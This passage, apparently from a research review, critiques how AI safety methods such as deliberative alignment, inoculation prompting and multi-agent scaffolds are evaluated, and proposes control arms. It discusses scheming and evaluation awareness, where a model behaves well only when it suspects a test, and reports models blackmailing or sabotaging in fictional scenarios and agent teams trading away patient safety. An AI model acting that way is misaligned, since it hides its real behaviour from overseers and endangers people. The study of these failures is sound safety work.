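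This doesn't mean the original results were wrong. Wen and colleagues had also been suspicious of them, and one team member had replicated them on another model with separate code. But a method that fails unpredictably is hard to use without the labels needed to notice the failure.

ICM also takes much more computation. Each time it considers a label, it has to recalculate the model's prediction for every example already labelled. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 of these model calls, and doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the total. Two rounds of bootstrapping need about three calls per example, or fewer than 800 for the same 256. With a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The simple methods therefore did well with far fewer model calls, whereas unfair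 comparisons usually favour the method that makes more.

TruthfulQA has a different problem, which may have helped both ICM and the simpler methods that enforce consistency. The consistency rule gives the model information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. This leaks part of the answer key into a method that is supposed to work without one. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. If all the listed answers are wrong and the model is told that they are either all true or all false, it can label them all correctly by recognising one obvious mistake.

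All the datasets are easier than the tasks ICM was designed for. They contain roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example has an objective answer, and no popular mistake is more noticeable to the model than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that such datasets make techniques like ICM look too good. Wen and colleagues had themselves found that ICM did no better than chance when they secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference.

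Training set size also matters. With more than ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. Nobody has tested ICM in the same way at that size, so its search could still be useful there.

### Training a prompt into the model

Wen and colleagues used a zero-shot baseline prompt that they call highly optimized and credit to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Askell and colleagues, however, reported that two of them had written the prompt "in an ad hoc manner". It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate.

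The prompt made base models behave better but ran to 4,600 words, more than half of what the models could read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were still there. With C for the prompt and X for ordinary text, the training minimizes

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model with the prompt, p_θ is the model being trained without it, and D_KL measures how far their predictions differ. This training differs from fine-tuning on the prompt's text. For example, a model given a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list would make the model assign higher probability to such lists, but it would not make the model start its next text with 64.

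Because the method tries to imitate a prompt, Askell and colleagues compared it with the prompt alone. In larger models, prompting and distillation reduced toxic text by similar amounts. When people chatted with both versions, they preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues describe as weak evidence that distillation lost something. A near tie counts in the method's favour because its purpose was to save space in the prompt.

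Deliberative alignment extends the idea to written safety rules and to models that reason before answering. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had the model write its reasoning and answers. Next, it deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from another model that was given the rules.

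The announcement compares o1, trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model was better at both resisting attempts to make it break its rules and answering harmless requests. This is good evidence about o1 as a system, but it can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, because o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, including its ability to reason at length.

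The announcement reports no arm in which the helpful-only model keeps the rules in its prompt at test time and gets no safety training. Adding one should take little extra work, since the method already runs the model that way to produce its training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which applied the method to open models, comes close to reporting such an arm. It counted the harmful responses that "teacher" models wrote with the rules in their prompts, and larger teachers wrote fewer. But those counts come from the training requests, and the models that learned from the teachers were weaker, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

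*Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety* did test putting safety rules in the prompt. The experiment was done for a Harvard course taught by one of deliberative alignment's developers. It compared a version of DeepSeek-R1 given various safety prompts with RealSafe-R1, a version with safety training inspired by deliberative alignment. With suitable prompts, the first model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on toxic requests and refused far fewer harmless ones. RealSafe refused at least 98% of the harmless requests, which were chosen because they were hard to judge.

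This is weak evidence against the training, because the two models have different base models, Qwen and Llama, and each condition had only three runs. RealSafe may also be a poor example of what deliberative alignment can do, since it refused so much.

Another way to test these methods is to change how the model uses its rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trained models to look up safety rules when needed. For comparison, it trained models on the same data rewritten so that the model appeared to remember the rules, with "According to my safety guidelines" replacing phrases about retrieving policies. These models got worse at general reasoning. That suggests looking rules up has an advantage, but the comparison also removed two penalties from the reinforcement learning, so the rewritten data was not the only change.

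### Instructions that shape the training data

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a prompt used only to write training data. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only the responses in which the model behaved well.

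| Training data | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% |
| Good behaviour, no added instruction | 15% |
| Good behaviour, written under the best added instruction | about 3% |

The instruction told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and avoid deception. Kutasov and colleagues removed it before training, so the model learned only from the responses. In both datasets the model resisted temptation, but the responses written under the instruction explained the ethical reasons more fully. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations, which rules out the amount of data as an explanation. The 3% is the best result from several instructions, so it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, but choosing the best is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

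A similar instruction did much less in another dataset, in which users ask the model for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The model wrote a response with an added instruction, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The full procedure reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, even though the added instruction was still in use. Estimates of how much such an instruction helps can therefore differ greatly between datasets.

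### When the model may know it is being tested

A model can score low on these tests without becoming safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate automated audit. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice data worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios, and it also improved the audit results.

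One possible reason for such a gap is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues' models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so that training could not have included descriptions of them. But a model can detect signs of a test in a scenario it has never seen described, and training on thousands of similar scenarios might make that easier.

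The problem is especially serious for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers would reject. Such a model has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to scheming in 2025.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 8.2%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The training would seem to have removed two-thirds of the misbehaviour, but the model would be as dangerous as before in real use.

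Adding an arm with the rules in the prompt would not solve this, because a page of rules about scheming is a strong hint that somebody is checking for it. Both the prompt and the training might appear to work because the model suspects a test. Researchers would need to measure how often the model suspects a test in each arm, and compare its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't. Even that comparison is imperfect, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

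### When removing the prompt is the method

Inoculation prompting trains a model with a prompt that asks for behaviour the developers don't want, whereas the prompts in context distillation and deliberative alignment describe behaviour they do want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the prompt was removed, but still often wrote in capitals.

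Their explanation is that the prompt makes the model expect Spanish. Training changes a model most when its predictions are wrong, so Spanish words that the model already predicts do little to change its general habits. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them.

The safety application is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect in three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

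The method uses a malicious instruction in training and removes it at test time, so the usual advice about ablations can mislead. An evaluator who insists on the same prompt in training and testing would leave the instruction in place and might conclude that the method had produced a dangerous model. The improvement after removing the instruction doesn't show that it was unnecessary in training. The right ablation trains a second model without the instruction and gives both models the same neutral prompt at test time.

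Tan and colleagues also used a good dummy control. One successful prompt described the model as often writing code with subtle errors but being otherwise helpful and harmless. The dummy prompt used nearly the same wording but did not mention errors. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, so the gain came from describing the bad behaviour, not merely from adding a prompt during training.

Tan and colleagues found that some prompts, including "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. A user could conceivably trigger this behaviour by accident, so a safety test should include a range of prompts, not just a single neutral one.

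The choice of inoculation prompt is also a form of tuning. A separate paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts which bring out more bad behaviour before training tend to prevent more of it afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare many prompts without training a model on each one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its original prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. It generated ten rewordings and kept the best, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A test with only the original wording could have made inoculation prompting look weaker than it is.

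### SHARD and its guidelines

The written guidelines in *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) help a model answer sensitive questions more usefully. The model rewrites a sensitive request to reflect a plausible harmless purpose, then uses this version to rewrite its original answer. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers, paired with the original requests. Eleven general guidelines from moral philosophy shape this process, along with others that cover particular kinds of harm.

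The study removed one component at a time from the pipeline, apparently before any fine-tuning. The table shows how often a judge model found the new answer more helpful than the original, minus how often it found the original more helpful. DNA and LinguaSafe are sets of sensitive requests.

| Wins minus losses (points) | Qwen3.5-9B, DNA | Qwen3.5-9B, LinguaSafe | Qwen3.5-27B, DNA | Qwen3.5-27B, LinguaSafe |
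|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 41.2 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| No guidelines | 44.7 | 53.1 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| General guidelines only | 28.1 | 36.7 | 64.7 | 60.9 |
| Request not rewritten | 37.8 | 46.5 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| Answer not rewritten | −53.6 | −6.3 | −55.1 | 5.1 |

Rewriting the answer matters most by far. The guidelines show how leave-one-out can mislead by making a component seem more important than it is. On the smaller model, removing only the category-specific guidelines lowers scores by an average of 18 points, but removing all the guidelines lowers them by about 2. The general guidelines appear to do harm by themselves, and the specific ones mainly undo it.

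Small differences in this table are not reliable, because the full pipeline with the smaller model scored 51.5 points on DNA in the paper's main comparison, about ten more than in the ablation. The paper also lacks a control that uses a plain request to rewrite the answer more helpfully. Such a request might achieve much of the gain, since the pipeline works nearly as well without guidelines.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested the guidelines in a simple prompt, along with an instruction to assume the user meant well. On DNA, five of six models gave answers that were less helpful than the originals. So the guidelines alone, at least in that wording, could not replace the rewriting.

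They also tried giving the pipeline the guidelines again while it rewrote its answers, and concluded that this did not help. Compared with the main results, the score fell in eight of twelve cases and never rose by more than about 4 points. The appendix text gives the baseline for this test as the original model, but a table caption gives it as the same pipeline without the extra guidelines. The text is probably correct, because if the caption were right, the extra guidelines would have helped some models a great deal, contradicting the paper's conclusion.

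This test took place before fine-tuning, in a pipeline that had already used the guidelines to rewrite the request. It shows that repeating the guidelines didn't help, but not whether they would help the fine-tuned model, which answers in a single call without seeing them. Fine-tuning worked well for most models. For example, the judge preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B's answers in 89.7% of cases and the original model's in 9.1%. The judge had also helped choose the training examples, but two other judges not used in training mostly agreed with it.

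## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the scaffold

Most of SHARD's gain came from an extra rewriting step in the scaffold. Researchers can measure a scaffold's contribution directly by changing it while keeping the model and the questions the same, so that training cannot explain any difference in the scores.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The October 2026 revision analyses 60,112 answers, and Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting them. The questions came from four sources:

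- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions
- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias
- 500 multiple-choice questions that test for sycophancy
- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 requests of which the model should refuse 125 and answer the rest

Depending on the test, an answer counts as safe if it is true, if it is unbiased, if it is not sycophantic, or if it correctly refuses or complies. A pooled safety rate therefore combines quite different properties.

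### Three scaffolds and a direct call

In the baseline condition, the model received each question in a single call. Gringras compared this with three scaffolds.

ReAct asks the model to alternate between thinking, using a tool and reading the result. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself. The program called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 24% of the recorded cases. Most ReAct answers therefore came from one call with a different prompt.

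In the critic scaffold, the model writes an answer, then the same model, with a different system prompt, checks that answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce, the model first splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls (workers) each answer one sub-question, and a final call (the reducer) combines their answers.

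| Change from a direct call (points) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(The rows for single benchmarks use only questions with a result in both conditions, so they can differ slightly from the raw rates.)

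Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. The changes with ReAct and the critic stayed within Gringras's equivalence margin of ±2 points.

That equivalence is mostly an artifact of averaging for the critic, which gained four points on TruthfulQA and lost nearly eight on BBQ. A different mix of questions would have changed the result. Only four of the twelve single-benchmark comparisons meet the ±2 standard.

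The critic's loss on BBQ came from passages that contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On passages that don't contain enough information to answer the question, where the unbiased response is to say so, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The most likely explanation is that a model warned about bias becomes less likely to name anyone, even when the passage identifies the person. The benchmark counts this as a safety failure, though a developer might call it a loss of usefulness.

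### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and one of the options is that nothing in particular happens. Map-reduce handles it in three steps:

1. The model reads the question and its options, and writes sub-questions, perhaps one about what makes the noise and one about what causes arthritis.
2. Each worker answers its sub-question in its own words, without seeing the original question or the options.
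3. The reducer reads the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

The recorded result is a letter, just as it is with a direct call, so nothing in the output reveals that the workers were answering open-ended questions. Gringras found this out by recording the intermediate calls for 150 map-reduce runs. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first step and 75 of the 150 inputs to the last. They appeared in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. (Some of the questions had no options to begin with.)

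Gringras tested whether this mattered by adding the answer options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The test ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ on five models.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
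| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The shares for single models are imprecise. For example, GPT-5.2's 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The workers also got an extra instruction along with the options, which may explain some of the recovery. A control with a similar instruction but no options would show how much the options contributed.

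Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce chain that shows the workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, this chain lowered the score by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28. On another 200 questions, asking the model to reason at length in a single call, with the options in view, changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the loss.

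### The same question with and without options

In a separate experiment, Gringras measured how much the answer format matters when the scaffold doesn't split anything up. He gave five models 220 questions, each written in both a multiple-choice and an open-ended form. The non-safety comparisons were MMLU (a general knowledge test) and a set of facts about AI.

| % safe or correct | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
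|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

On sycophancy, the question format changed which model scored highest. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 led with 57.1%, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. In open-ended form, Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. Someone who tested a new safety method in one format and the baseline in the other could report a gain of 5 to 20 points from the format alone.

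Grading differences may explain part of these gaps. A program checked the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the open-ended answers, so a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient judgments, but the auditor was also a language model, and no person has re-graded the answers blind.

These gaps don't explain the map-reduce loss, because they run in the opposite direction. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, open-ended answers scored about five points higher than multiple-choice ones, whereas map-reduce, which took the options away from the workers, lowered scores by 19 and 8 points. A plausible reason is that an open-ended answer goes straight to a judge, while the reducer still has to choose a letter, using notes from workers who didn't know the choices. The format experiment didn't test this, because every call in it contained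 the full question. In one of its arms, three calls answered the whole question and a fourth combined the results. Scores barely changed, and the number of safe or correct multiple-choice answers was 772 out of 1,100 with or without the extra calls, so adding calls did little harm when each one had the complete question.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Averaged over models, map-reduce hardly affected sycophancy. The share of non-sycophantic answers went from 33.8% to 34.2%. Individual models moved a great deal.

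| % non-sycophantic | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 questions per model, the changes for Opus and Llama are far too large to be noise. A developer who tested map-reduce only on Llama could have reported that it reduces sycophancy, while one who tested it only on Opus could have reported the opposite.

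In these questions, users describe themselves and their views, then ask for an opinion. Splitting the task can hide that description from the workers, so they can't tailor their answers to it. But the model sometimes copies the user's politics or values into the sub-questions. Gringras found such mentions in 50% of Opus's cases and 26% of Llama's. Opus gave non-sycophantic answers in 46.0% of cases without a mention and 18.7% with one. For Llama, the rates were 35.8% and 12.4%.

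That fits the idea that the workers are sycophantic only when they are given the user's details. It isn't proof, because the questions that lead a model to mention politics may be the ones on which it is most sycophantic anyway, and the reducer receives the whole description in every case. Re-running the test with the user's details removed from the sub-questions would settle it. Some of Llama's improvement could also come from the scaffold making its answers more erratic, which would raise a score of 11% because that is below what random guessing would give.

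### Findings that came from the scoring

Scaffolds change how a model writes, which can also cause errors in automated scoring. An earlier version of Gringras's analysis detected refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench by searching for keywords. A scaffolded model often reasons at length about a request before declining it, and a keyword search can mistake that reasoning for partial compliance. Gringras later returned to the registered plan, which used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

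| Exploratory finding | Keyword search | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in a measure of three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first of these findings largely held up. A fifth, which sorted the models into three types of safety behaviour, held for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones. So the keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five findings. The judge can also make mistakes, but a second judge, Opus 4.6, gave the same label in 95% of the cases where Gringras could compare them.

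Kim and colleagues' study of fine-tuning also counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. A training method or scaffold that changes how a model words its refusals could therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous without changing which requests it refuses.

Scoring errors can distort multiple-choice results too. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, the program that extracted answers read the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. This widened the gap between two toolkits to 48 points, because one tended to answer in full sentences and the other in single letters. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, after the statistical checks had missed it, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. In the main pipeline, taking the last answer in a response instead of the first raised Llama's accuracy on one set of BBQ questions from 76.7% to 93.0%.

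### The scaffold's own prompts

Each scaffold in the main comparison had its own instructions, and Gringras acknowledges that the results can't separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from the effect of its wording. The critic scaffold's drop on BBQ might come from having a critic at all or from how its prompt warned about bias.

A second experiment varied only the wording of the instructions. It used 300 questions from BBQ and 300 from TruthfulQA, and chains that always made the same four calls. The instructions ranged from a minimal review to an aggressive check for bias (on BBQ) or for misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). Compared with the minimal review, the aggressive check lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 1 point for Opus and 23 for Mistral, and raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six, by between 1 and 12 points. Because the structure was identical, the wording must have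 caused these changes. When a BBQ passage contained the answer, responses of "unknown" rose from 9.4% with a direct call to 31.6% under the aggressive check.

There are other reasons for caution:

- Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.
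- An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which may favour or handicap Opus.
- A configuration error limited each scaffolded call to 1,024 tokens of output instead of the planned 2,048, which could make the scaffolds look worse.
- None of the scaffolds could search the web or retrieve documents, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

### What changed between March and October

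The October revision corrected the data. In the March 2026 version, 2,000 of the sycophancy answers credited to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66 of GPT-5.2's answers were stored with the wrong question. Gringras removed these, along with some empty and unscorable responses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Pooled change under map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
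| Scaffolds that reduced sycophancy | All three | Only the critic |
| Map-reduce loss recovered by restoring options | 40–89% | 0–91% |
| Map-reduce loss credited to a real change in alignment | 11–60% | No estimate |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The last row estimates how reliably a single score averaged over benchmarks would rank models. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking stayed the same with other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 would mean that it was no help in predicting the ranking with them. The new formula also gives 0.00 on the old data, so the change comes from the exclusions. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.75 in March and 0 to 0.88 now. The March version's claim that model rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks was therefore too strong, but four benchmarks are still too few to justify a combined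 score.

Gringras also narrowed the claims about prompt content. In March, Gringras attributed any loss that remained after restoring the options to safety-related language in the workers' prompts, and claimed that map-reduce without such language had no effect. The revision still holds that wording changes scores, as the four-call experiment shows, but it treats that experiment as descriptive, partly because the plan had called for fresh questions and all 600 also appear in the main dataset. It no longer uses wording to explain the rest of the map-reduce loss. It also drops the claim that the format gap and the scaffold loss are the same problem, and calls a shared mechanism a hypothesis. These changes are sensible and don't affect the central result.

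### The same instruction on three models

The sycophancy results suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They wanted researchers to report the scaffold alongside any claim about alignment. They kept the parameters of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fixed and gave each model 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four conditions, which produced 180 transcripts.

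The four conditions are called scaffolds, but each was only a system prompt. One was plain, one told the model to ask for missing details first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two people who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user verify the answer. The table covers the 12 questions that left out important details.

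| Average verification score (0 to 2) | Plain | Clarify first | Plan first | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the last prompt, Claude reached the maximum score on all 12 questions, but GPT-4o showed no detectable change. Llama did best with the plain prompt, though the differences between its results across prompts weren't statistically significant. If only Claude had been tested, the last prompt would have looked like a general solution.

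With 12 answers per condition, GPT-4o's result is compatible with a true effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on how the individual scores were spread, so the prompt may still have some effect on that model. The result is not compatible with an effect as large as Claude's 1.58 points, so the difference between the two models is real in these data.

Whether it reflects the models is less certain. Vishwarupe and colleagues also print an example conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o under the same kind of prompt states its confidence, lists its assumptions and explains how to check the answer. They give it the full 2 points. Strangely, none of this shows up in the blinded test's average, and it would be worth confirming that the system prompt reached GPT-4o in those runs. The test also measured whether a model did what its prompt asked, not whether its answers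 were less harmful.

### Remedies for a team of agents

Some scaffolds divide a job among several agents, which creates new ways for the system to become unsafe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared ways of fixing this. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

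In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged. Since no program can meet both goals, the experiment measures which one the agents give up. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught.

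Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

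Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were extra agents, fellow programmers or the manager, and even when they were told to concentrate on the safety of the whole system. The best results came when the manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and named one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to edit anyone's code.

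| Gain in safety score over the plain team (points) | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

These are averages over the five models. The group chat's gain on sepsis and the safety lead's gain on the recommender are not statistically significant.

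Srinivasan and colleagues tested the lead and the document separately and together, so the gain can be divided between them. On sepsis, the lead has a Shapley average of 21.5 points and the document 10.3, with an interaction of −9.8, so their effects partly overlap. On the recommender, the document contributes more, with 6.2 points to the lead's 2.4. The advice to appoint a safety lead therefore rests mostly on the sepsis job. Even there, the benefit depends on the model, since the lead gained 79 points with Mythos Preview and nothing with Opus 4.1.

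The experiment has good controls for wording. A remedy that mentions safety might work by reminding the agents to care about it, so the researchers also tested a single agent with two added sentences about its responsibility for safety, and used its score to help set the target for the teams. In another arm, they told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw. This didn't reliably help, although the safety lead had received much the same message. Giving the job to one agent seems to matter more than the reminder.

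Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume somebody else will act. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Controlling for these behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage on sepsis from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the safety lead's gain from 26.4 to 6.4. The document's gain barely changed, from 15.2 to 14.4, so the document probably works differently, perhaps by making each programmer more cautious.

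This is decent but not conclusive evidence for the sepsis job. The researchers assigned the remedies but only observed the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage.

A higher safety score also doesn't mean a better program. Treating every patient, at $4,000 each, would catch all the sepsis cases and earn a perfect score. The remedies made the teams more cautious, as intended, but part of the gain came from spending more of the budget.

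In a third job, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients, and a language model scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's. The scores exclude runs that produced no proposal. The most runs were excluded for a single Sonnet 4.6 agent instructed to put business first, which lost 124 of 150. If that agent was refusing to write the proposals, the scores omit its safest behaviour and make the single agent look worse than it was.

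## What researchers would need to run and report

When a paper reports that a safety method worked, readers need to know whether a better prompt, extra model calls, more tuning or a change in scoring could have produced the same gain. Researchers can test most of these explanations with five arms:

- The bare model has a neutral system prompt and no safety method.
- The prompt-only arm has the best written instructions the researchers can find, including every rule that appears anywhere in the method.
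- The method-only arm has the method and the neutral prompt.
- The combined arm has both the method and the safety prompt.
- The dummy control keeps the safety prompt and the method's outward form but lacks its supposed active ingredient.

The first four arms form a small factorial design, so researchers can measure the separate effects of the method and the prompt and how the two interact. The most useful single comparison is between the combined arm and the prompt-only arm, because a developer can adopt the prompt with almost no effort and wants to know what the method would add.

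### Rules that keep the arms comparable

Every arm should have the same tuning budget. If researchers train ten versions of a model and keep the best, they should also write and score ten safety prompts. Ten prompts take far less work than ten training runs, but readers can check that the counts match. Training ten dummy versions as well would double the training cost, so researchers can reuse the method's settings for the dummy if they report that this favours the method.

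Researchers should also give every arm the same number of model calls, or plot each arm's score against the number of calls, for example at one, three and nine. The plot is more informative, because a method can score higher than another at three calls and lower at nine.

The answer format and the scorer should also stay the same across arms. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to always score outputs with the same criteria and graders. It adds that they may need different prompts for different models to see the best each can do. The same division makes sense for safety methods, so the prompt-only arm should use whatever wording works best on the model being tested.

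Using the same judge model in every arm doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes in different arms. Suppose 20% of answers are actually harmful in both arms. If the judge catches 80% of them in the baseline but only 60% in the method's more carefully worded answers, the measured rates will be 16% and 12%, and the method will seem to have reduced harmful answers by a quarter. People should therefore check a random sample of the judge's decisions from every arm, without knowing which arm each answer came from.

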